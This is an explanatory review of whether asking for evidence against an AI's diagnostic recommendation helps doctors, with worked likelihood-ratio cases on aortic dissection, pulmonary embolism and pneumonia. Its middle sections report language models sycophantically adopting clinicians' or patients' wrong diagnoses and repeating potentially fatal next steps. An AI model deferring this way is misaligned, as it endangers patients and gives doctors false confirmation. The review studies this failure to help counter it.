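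Radiologists who saw the list gave the AI's wrong first answer at least twice as often as those who saw the other formats. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so physicians stop thinking of others. In four of the 20 cases, the correct diagnosis wasn't on the list. In another three, it was second, so the radiologists had to recognise that it was better than the first.

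The evidence that the step-by-step format protected anyone from errors is weaker. Radiologists who saw it followed wrong answers about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. Much of their advantage may have come from better advice, since the AI's first answer was right 15 percentage points more often than in the list format, while the radiologists' accuracy differed by only 9.7 points. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, accuracy was 95.8% with the list, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and the step-by-step format had no significant benefit. They point out that this analysis excludes the cases where the AI's help made the most difference. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in another analysis, which adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct.

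Similar caution applies to the high rate at which radiologists followed wrong answers from the list. The AI made different mistakes in each format, and some may have been easier to believe. The researchers also counted any diagnosis that matched the AI's as following it, including mistakes that a radiologist would have made alone.

In one of the cases, the AI gave evidence against every diagnosis on its list except the first, which was wrong. A 59-year-old woman had pain and inflammation in an eye that had been blind for several years, and scans showed a mass behind the eye and many more in her liver. She had a melanoma that had started in the eye and spread. The AI's first diagnosis was metastatic carcinoma, a different kind of cancer that would have spread to the eye from elsewhere. The other four were lymphoma, sarcoma, sarcoidosis and an inflammatory condition. The AI gave a reason why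 each of these was less likely, which made the wrong diagnosis look stronger.

The step-by-step output reached the right diagnosis partly by treating the years of blindness as a sign of long-standing eye disease, but it too gave only reasons for its own answer. None of the radiologists in this trial had to look for evidence against the AI's first choice, so the results don't show how well a counterevidence prompt would work.

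They do suggest that "What else could this be?" is a poor substitute for a counterevidence prompt. A radiologist could answer it by reading out the other four diagnoses. Asking "Which finding does the first diagnosis explain worst?" would have directed attention to the blindness, because a cancer that had recently reached the eye doesn't readily explain it. The blindness might have been a coincidence, but the radiologist would have had a reason to ask which disease could explain both the old blindness and the new masses.

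## Can an AI give reliable evidence against its own recommendation?

Software could put the counterevidence prompt to the AI instead of the doctor. That would be quicker, and a language model may suggest diseases that the doctor has never seen. But a single mistake can then corrupt both the recommendation and the evidence against it. Suppose an AI system misreads a woman's low haemoglobin as normal in a laboratory report and suggests irritable bowel syndrome. When the doctor asks what would count against this diagnosis, the system lists anaemia. Because of the same error, it also reports that her blood count is normal, which falsely reassures the doctor.

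Some mistakes in a model's recommendation don't affect its answer when it is asked for evidence against that recommendation. A model may suggest a disease because the patient's story resembles it, and still identify, when asked, one symptom that doesn't fit. But this helps only if the model will contradict the doctor, which language models often fail to do.

### Models that agree with the doctor

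Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user whether or not the user is right. Guiducci, Saulle and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogical AI for Cognitive Bias Mitigation in Medical Diagnosis*, describe the medical version as an "acquiescence problem", in which models confirm a clinician's hypothesis instead of challenging it. In their example, a patient had bled heavily at the site of a recent operation, and a doctor told ChatGPT with complete certainty that the cause was an injury at home. ChatGPT called the diagnosis "very solid" and offered to base its list of alternatives on it. The researchers' system, DiDi, asked how a simple injury would explain such severe bleeding in a patient taking aspirin.

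This was one case, chosen to show the contrast, and the paper doesn't establish that the doctor was wrong. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* tested eight language models on 61 published hospital cases. Some models were run with different amounts of step-by-step reasoning, which made 21 configurations. Each configuration diagnosed every case 20 times alone and 20 times after reading a doctor's list of diagnoses and next steps, which it was told not to mimic.

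When the researchers removed the correct diagnosis from the doctor's list, the models left it off their own lists more often, by 5.4 percentage points on average. GPT-4o omitted it 29.8 points more often, while Gemini 3 Pro's rate hardly changed. When given an expert's list, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 points more often. Some of this gain may come from better reasoning, but the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis, so the models could also have copied it.

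The misleading doctor also proposed harmful next steps, some of which reviewers thought could cause a death. GPT-4o repeated 78% of those potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 attempts, and Gemini 3 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, repeated 11%. Doctors may find this copying harder to notice than flattery, because the model presents the borrowed steps as its own analysis.

The researchers then had a simulated doctor argue with the models. The doctor argued for the right diagnosis if a model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis if the model had chosen the right one.

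| Model | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

When a doctor disagreed with GPT-4o, it almost always switched to the doctor's answer, whether or not the doctor was right. Reasoning made GPT-5 much less likely to switch, even when the doctor was right.

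A doctor who asks "What counts against this?" isn't arguing for another diagnosis, so the question might sway a model less than such an argument would. But some models change their answers under very little pressure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 74% of its correct diagnoses when the doctor named an alternative without giving reasons, compared with 43% when the doctor gave reasons. It may have treated the bare statement as an expert's verdict, though the experiment can't confirm this. A model that drops its diagnosis when questioned may therefore have found no evidence against it, so the doctor has to judge the evidence it offers rather than whether it changed its answer.

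### A patient who insists on the wrong diagnosis

In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang tested the same weakness with simulated patients. They turned 1,273 multiple-choice questions for the US medical licensing examination into consultations. GPT-4o mini played the patient, and each of six models played the doctor. After three rounds of conversation, the doctor model chose one of the four answers.

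In the neutral version, the patient described the case fully and fairly. In the biased version, the patient believed one of the wrong answers and kept stressing whatever supported it. The contradicting information was still in the conversation, but the patient played it down.

The researchers also tried three instructions for the AI doctor: consider all relevant medical aspects, watch for bias in what the patient said, and separate objective facts from the patient's opinions before deciding.

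| Correct answers | Neutral patient | Biased patient | Biased, "consider all aspects" | Biased, "watch for bias" | Biased, "separate facts" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 69.5% | 63.3% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 54.0% | 49.0% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 29.6% | 32.8% | 19.1% |
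| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 39.8% | 37.3% | 33.0% |

The biased patient cost the models between 7 and 39 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo ended up no better than someone guessing among four answers.

Depending on the model, 47% to 81% of errors matched the patient's belief. Zuo and colleagues compare this with the one third they would expect by chance, since each question had three wrong answers. That baseline is probably too low, because they gave the patient the wrong answer that seemed most plausible, which models would often have chosen anyway. The drop in accuracy is better evidence that the patient misled the models.

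Only the instruction to consider all relevant aspects helped every model, and it recovered about half of the loss in the two strongest. The other two instructions made some models worse. Zuo and colleagues suggest that models can't easily detect bias when the patient's account is also medically plausible. Similarly, Lord and colleagues found that people benefited more from considering the opposite than from trying to be unbiased. But Zuo and colleagues report results for these instructions only with the biased patient, so "consider all aspects" may have made the models better at the questions in general.

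These were 2024 models facing an unusually stubborn patient, and the researchers acknowledge that milder, more typical bias would probably do less damage.

### Telling the model that the doctor is unsure

Prompts seemed to work better in the study of doctors' lists. The researchers tried two, separately and together, on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. One told the model that the user was an inexperienced clinician. The other added a statement from the doctor that began, "I am not confident in my reasoning". Without these prompts, GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis in 65.1% of its answers when given the misleading list, compared with 75.5% when it worked alone. Both prompts closed this gap, and the models still benefited from an expert's list.

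The prompts did little to help GPT-5 or Gemini rank the correct diagnosis first. Claude improved from 36% to as much as 43%, still slightly below its result without the doctor's list. This partly reconciles the two studies, because Zuo and colleagues required a single answer. A prompt can help a model keep the correct diagnosis somewhere on a list, but the gains were small when only the top diagnosis counted.

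The prompts also greatly reduced the number of mildly and moderately harmful steps that the models repeated consistently. But GPT-5 repeated 41% of the potentially fatal steps at least once without the prompts, and still repeated between 37% and 52% with them.

Another safeguard was to run the model many times and keep only the steps that appeared in more than half of its answers. Across all 21 configurations, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps repeated from 32% to 5%, while keeping 73% of the helpful ones. A hospital could try the same with counterevidence by discarding objections that the model raises only occasionally. This would remove some randomly invented objections, but not a mistake the model makes every time, such as one caused by an error in the record.

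### Giving the job to a second model

Another way to avoid a shared error is to have a different model check the case. Zuo and colleagues tried a version of this in which the original model talked to the patient, then o1-mini, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning, read the conversation and chose the answer. With a biased patient, accuracy rose by 10 to 39 points for five of the six models and fell by 1 point for GPT-4o.

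Much of this improvement came from using a better model. When o1-mini conducted the consultations itself, it scored 87.2% with neutral patients and 85.1% with biased ones, a drop of 2.1 points. When it read GPT-4o's conversations instead, it scored 85.2% and 72.8%, a drop of 12.4 points. GPT-4o's own score had dropped only 8.5 points when it answered alone.

A second model is not independent if it gets its information through the first. In these conversations, o1-mini couldn't ask the patient anything, and it read the first model's replies, which may have reinforced the patient's belief. A model that looks for evidence against a recommendation should work from the original record, ideally before it sees the recommendation or the doctor's opinion.

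### Naming the right alternatives

Even a model that resists pressure must identify which diseases to compare. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages, as a doctor would, and answered questions about possible diagnoses, then tests, the final diagnosis and treatment.

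The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential, the list of possible diagnoses. The estimated gap was about 21 percentage points. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where many of the researchers work, reported that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information. Models often failed to give a fully correct answer to more than 80% of the differential questions.

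That last figure makes the models look worse than they were, because a model got full credit only if it named every correct diagnosis and no incorrect one. Leaving out one of five correct diagnoses counted as a failure. The final diagnosis was also easier because it came after the test results. Rao and colleagues switched off the optional reasoning settings, so the models could probably have done better.

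Rao and colleagues conclude that language models "collapse prematurely" onto a single answer. Their data fit this, but a model could also fail by listing too many diagnoses, and the failure rate doesn't distinguish between these two errors. They also didn't give the questions to doctors, so the study can't show whether doctors would have produced better lists.

Leaving out a plausible diagnosis or listing too many unlikely ones would weaken the AI's counterevidence. If a model leaves bowel cancer off its list for a woman with cramps, it may not mention that nobody has checked her for anaemia. If it lists a dozen unlikely diseases, the doctor may overlook the one that matters.

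### When the model looks too hard for danger

Instead of always agreeing, a model might always find an objection. Nadkarni and Omar, in *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, tested 22 models on 100 sets of multiple-choice cases. Each set had a version with a distracting detail and one without. In one example, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and aching muscles for five days. The intended answer is a common respiratory infection. The distracting detail, that he returned from Nigeria a week ago, suggests malaria.

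Some of the tests used a prompt telling the models to give substantial weight to rare, serious diseases. In the cases without the distracting detail, the prompt reduced the average accuracy of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 65% to 43%. In 42% of their answers, up from 23%, they chose the less likely disease that the missing detail would have suggested, which is like suspecting malaria in a man who hadn't travelled.

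A different prompt told the models to rely on how common each disease is and to ignore vivid details unless they changed the odds. This raised the three models' accuracy from 45% to 69% in the cases with the distracting detail.

These scores reward the most probable diagnosis, but a doctor should test a feverish traveller from Nigeria for malaria even if an ordinary virus is more likely. The models had to choose one of four diagnoses with reasoning turned off, and couldn't recommend a test. In practice, an AI could keep the virus as its diagnosis and still point out that the patient hasn't been tested for malaria. But if the prompt asks only for danger signs, the AI will list them even for healthy travellers and people who never left home.

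### Assigning a challenger

Asking a model to object could turn its tendency to comply into an advantage, because complying would then mean disagreeing. In Microsoft's MAI-DxO (2025), a language model plays a panel of doctors, one of whom acts as devil's advocate. Without results from the same panel on the same cases with the devil's advocate removed, the system's overall accuracy can't show how much this role contributes, because the rest of the panel might account for any improvement.

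Some evidence suggests that models can distinguish good objections from bad ones. When the simulated doctor argued for a wrong diagnosis, 20 of the 21 configurations accepted a plausible alternative more often than one that the case contradicted. But GPT-4o still accepted 89% of the contradicted diagnoses, so in its case this ability was of little practical use.

Guiducci and colleagues use a challenger to make the doctor think rather than to improve the AI's own answer. Their system, DiDi, runs on GPT-4o and can play three roles. The "Framework Coach" leads the doctor from facts to hypotheses and then to tests, the "Socratic Guide" only asks questions, and the "Red Team Partner" argues for an alternative. Before each reply, the software searches the patient's documents and gives the model the three passages it ranks as most relevant. This makes the model less likely to invent facts, but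 a passage that contradicts the doctor may not be among the three. The search favours text that resembles the query, so a question about an injury could bring up notes on the injury and miss the medication list.

The researchers tried DiDi at a surgical centre in Italy. In one case, a 79-year-old patient had a paralysed leg, and the doctor suspected Guillain-Barré syndrome, which damages the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. DiDi asked whether any other signs, such as altered reflexes, made this diagnosis less likely. The doctor then supplied the contrary evidence, a positive Babinski sign, which is an abnormal reflex of the big toe that points to damage in the brain or spinal cord. DiDi replied that Guillain-Barré was now much less likely.

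Later in the same case, the doctor mentioned that the patient had long worked as a mechanic and asked whether there was a connection. DiDi reported a "strong correlation" between solvents and this kind of nerve damage, and said this supported a toxic cause. It agreed with the doctor's suggestion without giving any evidence against it, and the transcript contains no test that confirms a toxic cause, yet Guiducci and colleagues present the exchange as a success for the challenger role. The pilot shows that such a conversation is possible, but it didn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't show that the conversation improves diagnosis.

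### What a good answer looks like

An AI's evidence against its own recommendation is useful only if the doctor can check it. For the 61-year-old woman with suspected irritable bowel syndrome, the answers might look like this:

| Situation | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded finding counts against the diagnosis | "She is 61 and this began two months ago. Irritable bowel syndrome usually starts earlier in life." | "Some features may be atypical." |
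| An important test is missing | "There is no test for hidden blood in the stool. A positive result would make bowel cancer more likely." | A list of ten possible tests |
| Nobody has recorded a relevant symptom | "The notes don't mention her weight. Has she lost any?" | "Her weight loss suggests cancer." |
| The tests are done and all are normal | "Apart from her age, I found nothing that counts strongly against this." | A rare disease, mentioned for balance |

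When the AI cites a finding, it should show where it appears in the record. Software can then check that the text exists, but not whether it counts against the diagnosis. If the AI names a missing test, it should pick the one that would best distinguish the suggested diagnosis from its most important rival, and mention any serious risk it carries. DiDi did this when the doctor couldn't order an MRI because of the patient's pacemaker. It suggested examining the spinal fluid, but warned that the patient's blood thinner could cause bleeding around the spine.

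The AI should also keep its position when the doctor's reply doesn't answer the objection. The doctor in that case wondered whether an old brain haemorrhage had caused the abnormal reflex. DiDi replied that this was possible, but that the paralysis was new and still needed an explanation.

The hardest requirement for the model may be admitting that there is no strong objection. DiDi's instructions for the Red Team Partner tell the model to challenge the doctor's diagnosis and find contradictions in the record, but they don't cover cases where there aren't any. A designer could add, "If nothing in the record counts strongly against the diagnosis, say so." A general instruction not to flatter users wouldn't prevent invented objections, because they aren't flattery.

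The 2026 evaluations measured related abilities, but none scored the evidence a model gave against its own recommendation. Rao and colleagues scored lists of diagnoses, Zuo and colleagues scored final answers, and the study of doctors' lists measured copying and resistance to argument. To test this directly, researchers could ask a model for evidence against its recommendation both when it is right and when it is wrong, then count the invented findings and compare the strength of the real ones.

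## How does the prompt work in three diagnostic cases?

A doctor who answers a counterevidence prompt still has to decide how much the answer matters. The doctor can estimate this with likelihood ratios, whether the AI recommendation is wrong, is right, or mostly repeats what the doctor typed. The three patients below are invented, and their starting probabilities are illustrative. The ratios for their symptoms and test results come from a published review where one gives a usable figure, and otherwise from patient counts in single studies.

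### Chest pain, with a wrong recommendation

A 64-year-old man with high blood pressure comes to an emergency department with severe chest pressure that has built up over half an hour and spread to his back. The AI system suggests acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or the threat of one, and the doctor is about to give him an anticoagulant, a drug that stops blood from clotting. Then a prompt appears on the screen: "What finding would change what you do next, and have you looked for it?"

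The doctor thinks of aortic dissection, a tear in the inner wall of the body's main artery. The tear can cut off blood to one arm and widen the mediastinum, the space between the lungs that holds the heart and aorta. She hasn't checked for either sign. When she does, the pulse in his left wrist is much weaker than in his right, and the mediastinum looks wide on the chest X-ray.

Doctors sometimes mistake aortic dissection for acute coronary syndrome. Schönbeck, Björkelund and colleagues (2025), in *A missed diagnosis of acute aortic syndrome*, studied 98 patients with a dissection or a closely related condition in Swedish emergency departments. Doctors initially missed the diagnosis in 16 patients, and in 7 of those their working diagnosis was acute coronary syndrome. One patient in their seventies had a history of aortic aneurysm and sudden chest pain that spread to the back, but doctors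 took 19 hours to find the dissection.

Some doctors miss an aortic dissection after failing to ask basic questions. *Does This Patient Have an Acute Thoracic Aortic Dissection?* (Klompas, 2002) describes a study in which doctors asked only 42% of conscious patients with a dissection about all three features of their pain: its quality, where it spread and how intense it was at the start. They recognised the dissection in 30 of the 33 patients they had asked about all three, but in only 22 of the other 45. As Klompas points out, this doesn't prove that the questions helped, because doctors who already suspected a dissection may have asked more of them.

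For the man in the example, suppose the odds of dissection were 1 to 50 before the doctor checked, a probability of about 2%. This is far above the average in the Swedish study, which found about one case for every 6,400 emergency visits of any kind. His odds are higher because he has high blood pressure and pain in his chest and back.

Klompas pooled the results of several studies and found a likelihood ratio of 5.7 for a weak or missing pulse and 2.0 for a widened mediastinum or enlarged aorta. The doctor multiplies the starting odds by both:

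$$\frac{1}{50} \times 5.7 \times 2.0 = 0.228$$

Odds of 0.228 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.228/1.228, or about 19%. The pulse alone would have raised it to about 10%.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two findings are independent, both among patients with dissection and among those without it. If large tears tend to cause both findings, multiplying gives the second one too much weight. The best study in Klompas's review provides a partial check because it directly measured combinations of three findings: a pulse or blood-pressure difference, a widened mediastinum, and sudden or tearing pain. Patients with exactly two of them, like this man, had a ratio of 5.3, which would put his probability of dissection at about 10%. This is probably a little low because it counts the absence of sudden or tearing pain against dissection twice, once in his starting odds and again in the 5.3.

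The ratios are also uncertain. The pulse ratio of 5.7 combines results of 2.4, 2.7 and 47 from three studies, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 23. The man's probability of dissection would be about 4% with the lowest plausible values for both findings and about 59% with the highest.

Most of the data also came from patients whose doctors already strongly suspected a dissection, so the ratios might not apply to ordinary patients with chest pain. *Do we need a clinical decision rule for Acute Aortic Syndrome?* (Ohle, 2017) tested this with a low-risk comparison group and found that features such as a pulse deficit remained accurate.

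The doctor also has to be careful about what she counts as a finding. Among 610 emergency patients without dissection, 53% had a blood-pressure difference of more than 10 mmHg between their arms, and 19% had one of more than 20. Klompas therefore recommends ignoring differences below 20. The mediastinum is harder to judge. Radiologists in one study agreed only modestly about whether it was wide. Heart failure can also widen it, according to *A Novel Tool for Distinguishing Type A Acute Aortic Syndrome*.

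The doctor orders a CT scan of the aorta and holds back the anticoagulant until she has seen the result. She can do this and still think the AI is probably right. If the probability of acute coronary syndrome was 70% before she checked, it would still be about 58% afterwards, provided the two findings don't favour any of the other causes over it. The man could also have both diseases, because a dissection can block an artery to the heart and cause a heart attack.

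Whether the scan is worthwhile depends on more than which disease is likelier. Every patient who has it bears the cost, including radiation and a delay in treatment, but the main benefit goes to those with a dissection. If $p$ is the probability of dissection, the scan is worthwhile when

$$p \times \text{benefit to a patient with dissection} > \text{cost to each patient scanned}$$

To justify a scan at the starting probability of 2%, the benefit would have to be 51 times the cost, compared with about 10 times at 10% and 5.4 times at 19%. Klompas considers even a 4% chance of dissection too high to skip imaging if the doctor still suspects one. Ohle found that 98% of the advanced scans doctors had ordered to look for acute aortic syndrome were negative, so a scan at 10% or 19% would be unusually likely to be positive.

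How much of the benefit comes from withholding the anticoagulant is less certain. Klompas warns that giving anticoagulants or clot-dissolving drugs to a patient with a dissection can be disastrous, and according to *Aortic dissection*, drugs given for a presumed coronary syndrome increase bleeding after surgery to repair the tear. But *Use of Anti-Thrombotic Drugs and In-Hospital Mortality in Acute Aortic Dissection Patients* (Hori, Morikawa and colleagues, 2022) found no significant difference in hospital deaths between patients who were already taking such drugs when the dissection began and those who weren't, though already taking them isn't the same as starting them in the emergency department. Still, much of the scan's value may come from finding the dissection sooner. In the Swedish study, the median time to diagnosis was 19 hours for missed cases and 2 hours for the others.

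If the pulses had been equal and the mediastinum normal, the doctor would have used ratios of 0.7 and 0.3 instead. The probability of dissection would have fallen from 2% to about 0.4%. A later review, *Clinical examination for acute aortic dissection* (2017), gives a range of 0.14 to 0.60 for a normal mediastinum, which would put the probability between 0.2% and 0.8%. She could then reasonably have given the anticoagulant, unless something else made her suspect a dissection. Answering the prompt would have taken her a few minutes.

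### Breathlessness after surgery, with a correct recommendation

A 58-year-old woman had a knee replacement two weeks ago. She is now breathless, with a sharp pain when she inhales, a heart rate of 112 and one swollen calf. The AI correctly suggests pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The prompt on the screen reads, "Which finding here, if any, is unexpected in this diagnosis?" Her doctor answers that her oxygen saturation is normal, at 97%.

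The objection is true and medically sensible, since a clot in the lungs often lowers blood oxygen, but it is weak because many patients with an embolism have normal oxygen. BMJ Best Practice's *History and exam* gives a figure of up to 40%. In *Early Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism Related to Clinical Presentation and Vital Signs*, a study at a Saudi hospital, only 55.6% of patients with an embolism had a saturation below 94%.

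To weigh the objection, the doctor also needs to know how often oxygen is normal in similar patients without an embolism. No published ratio for a fingertip oxygen reading seems to be available, but *Diagnostic value of gas exchange tests* gives both rates for a related measure, the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood. It was above 80 mmHg, roughly the lower limit of normal, in 44 of 312 patients with an embolism and in 93 of 461 patients without one:

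$$\frac{44/312}{93/461} = \frac{0.141}{0.202} \approx 0.7$$

Suppose the doctor starts at 70%, which is plausible for a patient who worries an experienced clinician. *Does This Patient Have Pulmonary Embolism?* (Chunilal, Eikelboom and colleagues, 2003) found that between 46% and 91% of the patients whom clinicians had rated as high-probability had an embolism. Multiplying the starting odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33, by 0.7 gives odds of 1.63, which is a probability of 62%.

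Even this may overstate the objection. Of the 461 patients without an embolism, 191 still had abnormal lung scans, and normal oxygen was about as common among them (13%) as among patients with an embolism (14%). So if the alternative is another illness that also makes the lung scan abnormal, the ratio is about 1.1, and normal oxygen is not evidence against an embolism.

The doctor orders a CT scan of the arteries in the lungs, as she would have done at 70%.

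The same answer could do harm if she counted the objection without judging how strong it was. She might, for example, treat it like a finding with a likelihood ratio of 0.1, such as the loss of smell in the earlier influenza example. The probability would then appear to be only 19%, and she might delay the scan or send the patient home. Untreated embolism has a high death rate, which anticoagulants greatly reduce.

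A checklist makes this mistake easier. *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism* describes the Pulmonary Embolism Rule-out Criteria, which include an oxygen saturation below 95% among eight warning signs. A doctor who remembers this might think that normal oxygen helps to rule out an embolism. But the criteria are only for patients whose probability of embolism is already low, and they rule one out only if all eight signs are absent. This woman has four of the other signs: her age, fast heart rate, swollen calf and recent surgery.

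Another mistake is to write the evidence in two columns and compare their lengths. According to Chunilal and colleagues, surgery multiplies the odds of a clot in the veins or lungs by about 21. That figure applies to people in general, not to patients with suspected embolism, so the doctor shouldn't put it straight into Bayes' rule. But it shows how much two entries on a list can differ in weight. Between eight and nine independent objections, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.7, would be needed to cancel a single factor of 21.

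The objections on such a list may not be independent, either. A laboratory can use the same blood sample to calculate how much oxygen is lost between the lungs and the blood. In the same study, a normal result has a ratio of about 0.74. If the doctor counted both results as separate objections, the probability would fall to 55%, but she would be counting much of the same evidence twice, because the second result is calculated partly from the first. In the Saudi study too, normal saturation predicted the absence of an embolism on its own, but not when the researchers took other findings into account.

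A stronger answer to the prompt would have been, "I haven't seen a chest X-ray, and a collapsed lung would explain the pain and breathlessness." The X-ray is quick, and a collapsed lung needs different treatment. If the X-ray is clear, the doctor goes ahead with the scan.

### A cough, with an AI that agrees

A 74-year-old woman sees her family doctor after five days of coughing and breathlessness. The doctor hears crackles in her chest and thinks there is a 60% chance of pneumonia. He types, "74-year-old with probable pneumonia, cough, breathlessness and crackles. Do you agree?" The AI agrees and suggests an antibiotic.

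The value of this agreement again depends on how often the AI would also agree with a wrong diagnosis. Suppose that an AI system that judges the case for itself agrees with 90% of the doctor's right diagnoses and 30% of his wrong ones, and that one that mostly echoes him agrees with 95% and 80%. These rates are illustrative. Out of 100 patients like this one, 60 have pneumonia and 40 don't:

| | AI judges for itself | AI mostly echoes |
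|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, AI agrees | 54 | 57 |
| No pneumonia, AI agrees | 12 | 32 |
| Pneumonia, AI disagrees | 6 | 3 |
| No pneumonia, AI disagrees | 28 | 8 |
| Probability of pneumonia when AI agrees | 54/66 = 82% | 57/89 = 64% |
| Probability of pneumonia when AI disagrees | 6/34 = 18% | 3/11 = 27% |

Agreement from the AI in the first column raises the probability of pneumonia from 60% to 82%, while agreement from the echoing AI in the second column raises it only to 64%. The echoing AI also falsely confirms the doctor's diagnosis in 32 patients, compared with 12 for the first AI. He may well prefer the echoing AI anyway, because it agrees with him 89% of the time and the first AI only 66%.

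But when the echoing AI disagrees, the doctor should take the disagreement seriously. It lowers the probability of pneumonia from 60% to 27%, because an AI that rarely contradicts him is much more likely to do so when he is wrong than when he is right.

Partial echoing does a good deal of damage too. Suppose the AI repeats the doctor's diagnosis in a share $e$ of cases and judges the rest for itself, at the 90% and 30% rates. The likelihood ratio for agreement is then

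$$\frac{e + 0.9(1-e)}{e + 0.3(1-e)}$$

If the AI never echoes the doctor, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability of the diagnosis from 60% to 82%. If it echoes half the time, agreement raises the probability to only 69%, and if it echoes three quarters of the time, to 64%. If it always echoes, the probability stays at 60%. Asking the same system again in the same conversation doesn't help. A doctor who counted a second "yes" as new evidence with a ratio of 3 would wrongly put the probability at 93%.

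No published study seems to give these agreement rates for a doctor's suspected pneumonia, though several have shown that models defer to their users. In an example from *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a model replaced its correct first diagnosis with "Vorliera syndrome", a condition the researchers had made up and the patient believed they had. A hospital could estimate the rates for its own system by rerunning old cases whose diagnosis is now certain, once with the right suspicion and once with a plausible wrong one.

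The family doctor doesn't have such figures, but the prompt on his screen reads, "What would you expect in pneumonia that is missing here, and have you checked?" He would expect a fever, and realises that he hasn't taken the patient's temperature. He takes it, and it is 36.8 °C. Her oxygen saturation is 96%, and he now notices that her ankles are swollen, which makes him think of heart failure.

*Pulse Oximetry as an Aid to Rule Out Pneumonia* compares 26 primary care patients who had pneumonia on a chest X-ray with 81 who didn't. Their numbers give these approximate ratios:

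| Finding | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal sounds in the chest | 77% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Breathlessness | 50% | 75% | 0.7 |
| Temperature below 37.8 °C | 54% | 86% | 0.6 |
| Oxygen saturation of 95% or more | 54% | 79% | 0.7 |

Two of the findings the doctor had typed in support of pneumonia hardly supported it. Crackles were almost as common in patients without pneumonia as in those with it, and breathlessness was more common in those without it. These ratios are imprecise because they are based on only 26 cases of pneumonia, but they suggest that his 60% estimate may have been too high from the start.

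If he keeps the 60% and treats temperature and oxygen as independent, the two new findings lower the probability of pneumonia to 39% before he considers the AI. The AI's agreement then raises it to 66% if the AI assessed the case independently, but only to 43% if it mostly repeated his view. Either way, the temperature and oxygen readings are new evidence because he hadn't given them to the AI.

He shouldn't give the oxygen reading too much weight, though. In *Diagnostic discordance and differential diagnoses of community-acquired pneumonia in the emergency department*, the median oxygen saturation was 95% both in 648 patients with confirmed pneumonia and in 710 without it. Temperature differed slightly between the groups, and patients with higher C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, were more likely to have pneumonia. If he left out the oxygen reading, the two probabilities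 would be 74% and 53%.

The doctor can also learn more about the AI by restating the case neutrally. In a new conversation, he enters the patient's age, symptoms, temperature, oxygen saturation, crackles and swollen ankles, and asks for the most likely causes without mentioning pneumonia. This time the AI puts heart failure first.

If the AI now judges independently at the rates in the first column, its disagreement lowers the doctor's original 60% to about 18%. He shouldn't lower it again for the normal temperature, because the AI's answer already takes that into account. He also shouldn't treat the new answer and the earlier agreement as opinions from two colleagues. If the AI had put pneumonia first again, the probability would have been 82%, and the doctor would have had much better grounds for believing it was pneumonia than after the first answer.

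The changed answer doesn't prove that the AI was echoing him, since he also gave it new facts. To test this, he would have to enter the same facts with and without the words "probable pneumonia", preferably several times each because the model's answers can vary. A neutrally worded description can also be one-sided. If he had again left out the swollen ankles, the AI might have agreed with him because neither of them had taken the swelling into account.

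He decides to send the patient for a chest X-ray that afternoon before he prescribes an antibiotic. He also examines her for heart failure, which he hadn't considered when the AI first agreed with him.

### Which answers are worth pursuing

A doctor can often tell in advance whether an objection is worth checking, by working out what each possible result would do. The ratios from the three cases give these probabilities, with each finding taken alone and the AI's opinion left out:

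| What the doctor checks | Disease | Before | If abnormal | If normal | Would the next step change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulses in both arms | Aortic dissection | 2% | 10% | 1.4% | Yes: scan before the anticoagulant |
| Oxygen in the blood | Pulmonary embolism | 70% | 72% | 62% | No: scan either way |
| Temperature | Pneumonia | 60% | 84% | 48% | Probably: treat now or X-ray first |

Both the pulses and the oxygen can move the probability by about 8 percentage points, but only the pulses could change what the doctor does. At 2%, she would have given the anticoagulant, and at 10%, she has good reason to scan first. The oxygen couldn't change the decision because an embolism is likely enough to need a scan whether its probability is 62%, 70% or 72%.

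In all three cases, the useful answers gave a finding that the doctor could check and that would change what the doctor did next: a weak pulse, a collapsed lung on an X-ray, or the absence of a fever. "Her oxygen is normal" was equally true and easy to check, but it was less useful because the doctor would have ordered the same scan whatever the reading.

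## Do such prompts change decisions made with AI advice?

No published trial seems to have asked clinicians what would weaken an AI recommendation and then measured their decisions. In the most similar experiments, software supplied the contrary evidence. In one, this improved doctors' decisions when they trusted the AI most. In two others, any gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

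An exact test would ask clinicians to find counterevidence themselves while an AI recommendation was on the screen. The closest experiments gave clinicians a recommendation but also gave them the reasons to doubt it. In a less similar experiment, orthopaedists saw contrary evidence but no recommendation. The least similar experiments had laypeople judge house prices, incomes and meals. Fregosi and colleagues don't yet seem to have published results from their comparison of judicial designs, in which clinicians read arguments for two competing diagnoses.

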